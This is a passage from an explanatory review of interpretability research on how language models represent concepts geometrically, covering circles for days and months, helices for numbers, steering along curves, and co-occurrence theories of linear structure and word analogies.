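To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

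In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues then moved the activation at "Monday" to the point on the circle for another day. They calculated this point from the sine and cosine instead of copying it from another run, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

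### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an order, but they also have patterns that repeat, such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B combine the two. In their formula, the activation for a number a is a matrix C multiplied by this list:

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

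The first entry traces a straight line, and the others trace four circles, one for each period T. With only one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. The circle for T = 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle for T = 10 separates numbers by their last digit.

This arrangement can place consecutive numbers farther apart than numbers that differ by 10. If we ignore the straight line and give all four circles a radius of 1, the distance from 17 to 18 is 2.40, but the distance from 17 to 27 is 0.62, because 17 and 27 are at the same point on three of the circles. The real circles differ in size, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distances and cosines between numbers rise and fall periodically.

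To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with either the activation for the right number or an approximation to it. The table shows how much each replacement at the best layer raised the score of the right answer.

| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Circles without the line |
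|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 6.83 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 |
| Remainder of a after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.34 |

For addition, the helix works better than the same number of principal components. A polynomial in a, which curves but doesn't repeat, scores 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. The straight line helps surprisingly little with addition, raising the score from 6.83 to 7.21.

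The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may also represent numbers in other ways, and their claim that the models rely on the helix is limited to addition.

### Six months after August

Some models arrange the months in a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by going halfway round a circle.

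The evidence comes from moving part of an activation from one prompt to another. When the researchers moved the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In transfers from month questions to addition problems, the answer was never a month, and it matched the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those with an extra 100. Month questions with the same answer but different sums also had different effects. For example, questions whose answer was March led the model to answer the addition problem with 3 or 15, depending on the question.

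The timing fits this account. The model combines its inputs at the last token of the prompt in layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues don't contradict the earlier interventions, which changed the circle at the word "Monday". Those interventions show that later layers get the starting day from the circle. They don't show that the layers do the sum by rotating it, which is a further claim, and for Llama 3.1 8B it now looks false. (Nobody ran the new experiments on Mistral 7B.)

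The model does use circles to calculate the sum, but their periods follow the decimal system instead of the calendar. At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in questions about days, months and hours, as well as in ordinary addition. They could change the answers to calendar questions using probes trained only on addition, but only by making the circles ten times their normal size. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that perform the addition in all four tasks.

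### Distance along a curve

A representation manifold is a curve or surface along which a model arranges the values of a concept. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain how cosines could encode distances along such a curve.

They scale each activation to length 1, and assume that for two nearby values, a distance d apart, the cosine falls smoothly as d² grows:

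cosine ≈ 1 − c d²

where c is some positive number. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × cosine, which here comes to 2c d². The distance is therefore √(2c) × d. If we go along the curve in many tiny steps and add them up, the total length is √(2c) times the total change in the value. A path along the curve that is twice as long then means twice as large a change in the concept.

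The assumption covers only nearby values. For distant ones, the cosine can be misleading. Suppose a model represents dates with two circles, a larger one that goes round once a year and a smaller one that goes round once a quarter. (The smaller circle would help it to predict text about company results, for instance.) If the squared radii are ⅔ and ⅓, the cosine between two dates is

cosine = ⅔ cos θ + ⅓ cos 4θ

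where θ is 30 degrees for each month between them. For small θ, in radians, this is about 1 − 3θ², so c is 3 and the length along the curve is √6 × θ.

| Months apart | Cosine | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.85 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 5.13 |
| 5 | −0.74 | 6.41 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 7.70 |

Cosine similarity correctly ranks the date one month away as the closest of these dates. But it ranks a date three months away as closer than one two months away, and a date six months away as closer than those four or five months away. So the claim that related concepts are neighbours can hold for the nearest values but not for the rest.

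Modell and colleagues suggest that models' curves bend like this because later layers can then extract more information from them with linear formulas. With only the yearly circle, no linear formula could separate the last month of every quarter from the first. Adding the quarterly circle makes this easy but uses two more dimensions.

They tested the theory on three concepts. For dates and colours, they used vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, and for years, GPT-2 activations processed by a sparse autoencoder. They estimated distance along each curve by adding up short steps between neighbouring points. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the actual time between the dates, although the cosine similarities didn't fit the theory for dates far apart. The support for colours was weaker.

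The years from 1900 to 1999 were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they weren't evenly spaced. The fit became very good (0.99) when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as 1900 to 1909. They chose the logarithm after the even scale had failed, so it needs testing on other models. But it is consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that Llama-2 represents time in its own coordinates, which a probe then has to convert into years.

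A probe can predict years very accurately even when their representations lie on a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found this with static word embeddings, in which each principal component rises and falls like a wave over the years. In an idealised version, a single wave that rises once over the century and flattens at both ends accounts for 98.6% of the variation in the year. Adding a wave with three times the frequency raises this to 99.8%. So a probe can achieve a high R² for dates, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's study, even if the dates lie on a curve that bends in many other directions.

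Karkada and colleagues call the faster waves "ripples". Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a curve of this type for character counts in text, and Karkada and colleagues cite that work as evidence that models use the shape to count up and down.

### Storing position as size

In all of these cases, the angle or the place on a curve carries the information, but the length of a vector can carry it too. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Csordás and others, which found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, store a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.

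For example, an invented network could read three letters, each A or B, and keep a vector with one entry for A and one for B. The first letter in the sequence adds 100 to its entry, the second adds 10 and the third adds 1, so "ABA" becomes (101, 10). To recover the sequence, the network takes the letter with the larger entry, A, as the first letter and subtracts 100 from that entry. That leaves (1, 10), so the next letter is B. Subtracting 10 from B's entry leaves (1, 0), so the last letter is A.

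The two entries always add up to 111, so all eight possible sequences lie on a straight line. In order of the first entry, they are BBB, BBA, BAB, BAA, ABB, ABA, AAB and AAA. No linear probe can read the third letter, because it alternates between B and A along the line. This representation has fewer dimensions than the circle of days, only one, but is much harder to read with a linear method.

### Is a circle still linear?

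Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, and that any point in a plane is a combination of two directions. An activation can still be a sum of features if each feature may contribute a vector from a small subspace instead of a multiple of one fixed vector. After an earlier version of their paper set off a debate about terminology, Engels and colleagues added a note saying that their features are linear in this sense, and that they object to the idea that each feature has only one dimension. Yao and colleagues also consider the circles compatible with linearity, and point out that an invertible linear map turns planes into planes just as it turns lines into lines.

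The reply works for days, months, the helix and the rippled curves, but less well for the onion. The onion also lies in a small subspace, but linear probes can't read it.

Allowing a feature to occupy several dimensions also makes the hypothesis weaker. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional subspace, so finding the days of the week in six dimensions would tell us nothing. Finding them in a plane is informative, as is finding a hundred numbers in the nine dimensions of the helix. A claim that a feature is linear in this broader sense should therefore include how many dimensions the feature has and how many values it covers.

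The reply also doesn't justify methods that assume a single direction. On the circle of days, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. No single steering vector can therefore move every day to the next one. A rotation can, but it adds a different vector to each day.

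### Steering along a curve

Steering in a straight line also causes a problem on a circle because the path cuts through the middle. The point halfway from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where the model has little information about which day is meant.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the model's activation from one answer to another along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight path, probability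 jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

A curve was also fitted to the model's normal output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activations matched distances along this curve, and how far steering moved the outputs away from it.

| Concept | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along the curve | Deviation, straight steering | Deviation, curved steering |
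|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The correlations support the theory that distance along the curve is more meaningful than straight-line distance, especially for ages. The steering results favour the curve less than they seem to, because the curved and straight paths start and end at the same points. Following the curve doesn't help if the goal is only to change "Monday" to "Thursday". It helps when the goal is to stop partway, which makes sense only if the points in between are meaningful.

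The days of the week may not form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle were continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with exact times. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those caused by the times.

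They also gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the predicted hour up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

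Gupta and colleagues tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent uncertainty, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it towards the other day. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. The words before "Monday" moved its activation a good deal, but when the researchers replaced "Monday" with each of the other six days, the same words moved the activations for those days in much the same way.

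The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found also depend on which layer is steered. They steered at layer 28, which is close to the output, so a small change there affects the probabilities fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. This pattern arises partly because the day names are separate words in the vocabulary, but a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output.

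Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, which happen to form a circle. Days are about the easiest case for this conclusion, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Colours and ages have values in between, and a smooth curve may describe them much better. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

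## Why does training on text produce this geometry?

Several theories explain both nearness and linear structure by how often words occur together. The most complete ones concern static word embeddings. The training text affects those vectors only through a table of co-occurrence counts, so one can calculate the geometry directly from the table.

### From a table of counts to a set of vectors

Karkada and colleagues start from a 2025 result about word2vec and similar methods. These methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a table M with one row and one column for each word:

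M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is the probability expected by chance. M is close to the PMI (with natural logarithms) but is always between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, "tea" and "drink" occurred together 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, so M is 0.57 and the PMI is 0.59.

An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when M multiplies it:

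Mφ = λφ

The number λ is its eigenvalue. If we order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, ignoring signs, word i gets the vector

w_i = (√|λ₁| φ₁(i), √|λ₂| φ₂(i), …)

and the list stops after as many entries as the vectors have. With enough entries and no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of w_i and w_j is exactly M_ij. Words that often occur together then have large dot products, which is one source of nearness. Whether the space also has straight directions depends on what the eigenvectors look like.

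Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, so the table alone doesn't determine the angles between vectors. The same is true of a language model's predictions. Karkada and colleagues get definite angles by assuming that the two sets of vectors start training as rotated copies of each other.

### Why king, man, woman and queen form a parallelogram

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as "royal" and "female". They assume that each attribute independently affects how often the word appears near other words, so the effects multiply.

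Suppose two words of the same gender occur together 1.2 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words of different genders 0.8 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.6 and 0.4.

| Pair | Gender factor | Royalty factor | Ratio to chance | Logarithm (PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, king | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| king, queen | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| king, man | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | −0.73 |
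| king, woman | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −1.14 |

The rows for the other three words follow the same pattern. A table built this way has the same four eigenvectors whatever numbers we choose for the factors. The next table shows them before scaling to length 1, with their eigenvalues for the ratios and for the logarithms.

| Eigenvector | king | queen | man | woman | Eigenvalue, ratios | Eigenvalue, logarithms |
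|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | −0.97 |
| Royalty | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.40 | 2.77 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gender × royalty | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.48 | 0 |

The last eigenvalue is zero for the logarithms because a logarithm turns the product of the two factors into a sum, which leaves no term that depends on the combination of gender and royalty. Each vector then has only two entries, apart from a constant that is the same for every word. With gender first, "king" is (−0.45, 0.83), "queen" is (0.45, 0.83), "man" is (−0.45, −0.83) and "woman" is (0.45, −0.83), so king − man + woman is exactly "queen". The same table produces neighbours as well as directions. "King" is closer to "queen" (0.90) than to "man" (1.67) because royalty has more effect than gender on which words appear near these four.

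With the ratios, the fourth eigenvector distorts the parallelogram. The step from "king" to "queen" has a cosine of only 0.25 with the step from "man" to "woman", and the word nearest to king − man + woman is "king". Vectors without the fourth entry would solve the analogy perfectly. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, for any number of attributes, the analogies are exact with logarithms, however strong or weak the attributes are, but nearly exact with ratios only if the attributes have weak effects of similar size and the vectors have at most one more entry than there are attributes.

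They compared this with embeddings of 10,000 words from Wikipedia, using the questions from the Google analogy test. As predicted, logarithms were always more accurate than ratios, and their accuracy levelled off instead of falling as the vectors got longer. In simulations, analogies also held despite random noise in the table and the removal of 85% of the possible words.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) had already proved, with explicit error terms, that analogies follow when the vectors reproduce the PMI table. Other theories assumed that word vectors spread out equally in every direction. Korchinski and colleagues object that this would make all the important eigenvalues equal, whereas in real text they vary widely.

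The new theory may also help explain why analogies often fail. It applies to relations that switch one attribute and leave the others unchanged. "Sofa" and "couch" differ in no obvious attribute, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same vector step between every pair of synonyms.

### Twelve months in a circle

Karkada and colleagues replace the yes-or-no attribute with a continuous one, such as the time of year. They assume that M, which measures how often two words occur together relative to chance, depends only on how far apart the words are along that attribute. M should then be about the same for January and February as for November and December. They call this translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves M unchanged.

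To see what follows, let C(r) be the value of M for two months that are r months apart, and take a wave that goes round k times a year, with the value cos(30° × k × m) in month m. When we multiply the table by this wave, the months r before and r after month m together contribute

C(r) [cos(30°k(m − r)) + cos(30°k(m + r))] = 2 C(r) cos(30°kr) × cos(30°km)

The last factor is the original wave, and everything before it is the same for every month, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the values of C. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the two waves have equal weights and together trace a circle.

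C determines only the size of each circle. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fits the Wikipedia counts well. Suppose that C halves with each extra month, and that we add up the contributions from both ways round the year and from any further laps. With q = ½, the eigenvalues are

λ_k = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30°k) + q²) = 0.75 / (1.25 − cos(30°k))

For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 3, 1.95, 1 and 0.6. The wave for k = 0 is constant, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the wave that goes round once a year, so the first two principal components place the months in order around a circle. Its radius is √(1.95/6) = 0.57. The second circle, which the months go round twice a year, has a radius of 0.41.

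| Months apart | C | Distance on the first circle | Distance using all the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.14 | 1.39 |

In a plot of the first circle, July is nearly four times as far from January as February is. In the full space it is only 1.4 times as far, because the faster waves separate neighbouring months too. A two-dimensional plot can therefore make the arrangement of the months look much more circular than it is. Adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle shape.

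In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the angles on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Going from one month to the next turned the vector by a median of 31 degrees on the first circle, where the theory predicts 30, and 66 degrees on the second, where it predicts 60. The symmetry was only approximate, since replacing each entry in the table with the average for its distance accounted for 87% of the variation.

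### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, since 1700 is not next to 2020. For a scale with open ends and an exponential C, Karkada and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't fit a whole number of times into the period. The slowest wave rises from one end of the period to the other, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, these two form an arch, and the faster waves add the ripples.

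The years in Wikipedia embeddings follow this curve closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has a great many articles about the war years, so pairs that include one of them don't appear together at the same rate as other pairs of years equally far apart.

Places need two coordinates, so the theory predicts a curved sheet instead of a curve. The formulas require regular spacing, which American states don't have, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically. They assumed that M falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states, and chose the rate by eye. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and the leading components of word embeddings show similar patterns. The comparison is visual and covers only 48 states. On a world map, borders should break the symmetry, because two towns on either side of a border probably appear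 together in fewer texts than two towns equally far apart within one country. That would fit the evidence that probes of Llama-2 are much better at identifying countries than at ordering places within them.

### How a linear probe straightens a curve

A linear probe can approximate a straight line by adding up waves. The best linear formula for the number of the day had an R² of 0.66 on a single circle. Adding a second circle, which goes round twice a week, raises R² to 0.87. A third makes the fit perfect, but the probe then has six weights and a constant for seven days, so it could fit any labels.

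For a long cycle with many points, Karkada and colleagues' formula gives an R² of 0.61 with one circle, 0.76 with two and 0.94 with ten. R² rises slowly because the labels jump from their highest value to their lowest where the cycle closes, and smooth waves approximate jumps poorly. Years and places on a regional map have no such jump, so a single wave was almost enough in the idealised century described earlier.

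They also prove an upper limit on the share of variation left unexplained for cyclic scales when a probe uses only the first r principal components. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for one coordinate and 1/√r for two, so halving it for a map, which has two coordinates, takes about four times as many components.

In a test on the years from 1900 to 2020, probes were trained without a penalty on 60 randomly chosen years and tested on the rest. The training error fell about as predicted. The test error peaked sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, but ridge regression removed this peak.

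This may explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on principal components put places in roughly the right order with few components but needed many more for accurate coordinates. The first components are the slow waves, which already contain the rough order. The direction such a probe finds is a weighted sum of waves, so no single component has to correspond to latitude.

### Removing the months from each other's company

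The calculation so far assumes that the table contains the right values for pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues tested what happens without them. Their abstract describes this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but in the experiment itself they edited the table, setting each entry for a pair of months to the level of chance. Vectors with 1,000 entries, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The dot products between months also came out close to the values from the original table. (They left "May" out when they computed the principal components, because it is also a verb.)

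The information must come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. "December" and "January" therefore occur near similar words even if they never occur near each other, just as "coffee" and "tea" had similar rows in the earlier table, although it didn't record whether they occurred together.

Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word a peak time of year. Averaged over the year, the PMI of two such words depends only on the time between their peaks, so the symmetry follows from the model. Suppose 1,000 seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, and the PMI of each pair is 0.1 times the cosine of the angle between their peaks. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave is then 0.1 × 1,000/2 = 50. Deleting the entries that pair one month with another, for twelve evenly spaced months, changes this eigenvalue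 by at most 0.1 × 12/2 = 0.6, so the wave hardly changes and the months keep their places on it.

This works only if the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Vectors with very many dimensions would also reproduce the edited entries, including the false information that months are unrelated.

Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by comparing their vectors with those of the months, so we would expect them to help. Randomly chosen words also helped, but it took more of them.

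Analogies are similarly robust. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chiang and others, in which analogies such as the one with "king" and "queen" still held when the training text had no sentences containing both words of a pair. So a model doesn't need to read that January follows December, or that a queen is a female king, to learn vectors that reflect these facts.

### Do large models follow the same pattern?

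Karkada and colleagues compared their curves with activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The activations for months formed a similar circle, and those for years formed a similar curve. They also found the slow patterns across the map of American states in both Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a text into a single vector.

Some of the differences come from the tokenizer. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations. For the states, Gemma's first component mostly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

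Counts of word pairs may matter so much to a model that processes whole passages because its later learning builds on simple correlations between tokens. Karkada and colleagues suggest this, citing several studies in which language models learned such correlations before more complicated ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a related analysis to next-token training and describes concepts as emerging from the principal components of the training data's statistics.

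The evidence for large models is still a resemblance between shapes. Karkada and colleagues edited the table used for word embeddings but didn't train a language model on edited text. If a language model trained on text without seasonal clues still arranged the months in a circle, the explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete, for language models.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from shifts along a line or circle to other symmetries. They prove that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the vectors, and only the sizes of those patterns depend on the text. For shifts around a cycle, the patterns are the sines and cosines that Karkada and colleagues found.

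The first new case is music, with each of the 24 major and minor chords treated as a word. Transposing a piece moves all its chords by the same interval, while inversion turns the scale upside down and swaps major with minor. A table that obeys both symmetries exactly has 19 free numbers instead of 300, and it accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table from 371 Bach chorales. The theory then predicts that major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98. The order around the circles is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe how keys are related. Average activations in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, showed the same arrangement, with a cosine of 0.91.

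The second case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported earlier in 2026 that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the similarity of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the patterns should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on the surface of a ball. The three that vary most slowly are the *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates of each star, so plotting the stars along them gives a sphere. There should also be faster-varying patterns, five at the next level and seven at the one after.

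Storan and colleagues found these levels in the expected order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between the stars' actual and predicted positions was 0.92 for the sphere and 0.73 for the next level, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the stars. The angle between two stars accounted for about half of the variation in their similarity, which means that much of what the activations contain is unrelated to position.

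They also looked for the pattern in text. They found no sign of it in a Wikipedia sample, probably because many of the objects' names usually mean something else there. They then tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which nearby objects tended to occur together. Vectors from these books gave an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Because they picked the books for having a related pattern, the result shows that some texts contain enough information to produce a rough sphere, but not that Mistral learned its sphere from such texts.

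### An explanation from next-token prediction

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) start from next-token prediction instead of a table of word pairs. They assume that each possible next token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. The preceding text fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

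The log odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the final activation, h(x), and the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors, γ(queen) − γ(king).

If gender is independent of the other concepts, a well-trained model should give "queen" and "king" the same odds as "woman" and "man" in every text that leaves gender open. The dot products for the two pairs are then equal, so

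h(x)·[(γ(queen) − γ(king)) − (γ(woman) − γ(man))] = 0

for all of these texts. The two steps can therefore differ only in directions at right angles to all of those activations. Within the part of the space that such texts use, they are the same.

Independence is a strong assumption, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument, based on texts that do fix the gender. After a text that requires a woman, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. The softmax never gives exactly zero, so training can always improve the prediction a little by making the step Δ from the male word to the female one longer. In simplified form, the loss for each pair is

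exp(−h_f·Δ) + exp(h_m·Δ)

where h_f is the activation for a text that requires a woman and h_m the one for a text that requires a man. Every pair has the same two activations in its loss. If we hold those activations fixed, gradient descent, the usual method of training, turns every step towards the same direction, the one that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The steps keep growing, so their different starting points matter less and less.

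If the activations are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles to one another with equal lengths, the difference h_f − h_m ends up in this direction too. The word-pair direction and the steering vector would then be the same under the ordinary dot product. This could explain why the ordinary dot product works fairly well in Llama-2, a result that surprised Park and colleagues.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines between steps for the same concept were all at least 0.97, even though Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies between concepts at random. For Llama-2-7b, they subtracted the activations for sentences in one language from those for their translations. The difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the direction from French to Spanish words than with the directions for unrelated concepts. This alignment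 was much weaker than in the simulations, which is unsurprising because translations differ in more than language.

The two theories are compatible but use the data differently. Karkada and colleagues can predict the size of each circle from how often words occur together. Jiang and colleagues' second argument depends mainly on which words a text rules out, and hardly at all on exact frequencies. Their theory covers only yes-or-no concepts, so it doesn't explain circles or maps.

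### Why directions are rarely perfectly parallel

Gradient descent makes the steps between concepts perfectly parallel only in the limit of endless training on a simplified problem. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculate what happens before that limit. They study a network without non-linear functions that learns labels for objects with two properties, shape and colour. They measure the cosine α between the step from circle to square for red objects and the same step for blue ones.

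Anything that depends on the combination of shape and colour lowers α. If ν is the strength of this combined pattern divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The royal example works the same way. With ratios, the eigenvalue was 0.48 for the combination of gender and royalty and 0.80 for gender alone, so ν is 0.6 and α is 0.25, the cosine found in that example.

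At the end of training, α depends on the inputs and the labels together:

α_final = (1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_labels)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_labels))

If both values of ν are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If either is zero, α ends at 1, which is why earlier proofs, which assumed separate labels for each property, predicted perfect alignment. During training, α can rise and then fall, and the size of the starting weights affects its peak. Alignment in an image-recognition network that Yang and colleagues trained also peaked and then settled well below 1.

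Imperfect alignment makes probes transfer less well. Suppose we train a probe to tell circles from squares on red objects and test it on blue ones, and the step from circle to square is four times the standard deviation of the noise. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the probe is wrong about 2% of the time if α is 1, 16% if α is 0.5, and 31% if α is 0.25. Imperfect alignment may explain why the truth probes that worked on one type of statement failed on another.

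Yang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a non-linear function lowers α. They found the same effect in Gemma 4 and in DINOv3, an image model, where removing non-linear functions made probes transfer better. In their theory, deeper networks have better-aligned directions.

### The gap in the middle

None of these theories covers the intermediate layers of a language model, where experiments usually find the clearest linear structure. The performance of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes levelled off around the middle layers of Llama-2, and Storan and colleagues used layer 72 of Mistral Large 2 because it gave the best linear readings of the stars' positions. Karkada and colleagues and Storan and colleagues prove their results for static word vectors, which have no layers. Jiang and colleagues cover the final activation and the unembedding vectors, but their model gives each text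 its own vector without any layers to compute it. Yang and colleagues follow directions through several layers, but only for two properties and in a network that learns from labels.

The explanation from word-pair counts is probably incomplete largely because it leaves out context. When Gemma 2 2B receives only the word "May", the word's activation stays out of place among the other months in every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", its activation moves into place as it passes through the layers. Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this. A table of word pairs also can't distinguish Moscow in Russia from Moscow in Idaho, and static vectors gave a much lower R² for places than Llama-2's activations did. The counts may explain why places form a map, but not how the layers make it more accurate.

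It is also unclear why the structure becomes less distinct in the last layers. The middle layers may hold information that is useful for many later words, which the last layers then convert into scores for the next token. If so, we may not learn much about the middle layers from a theory of the final activation.
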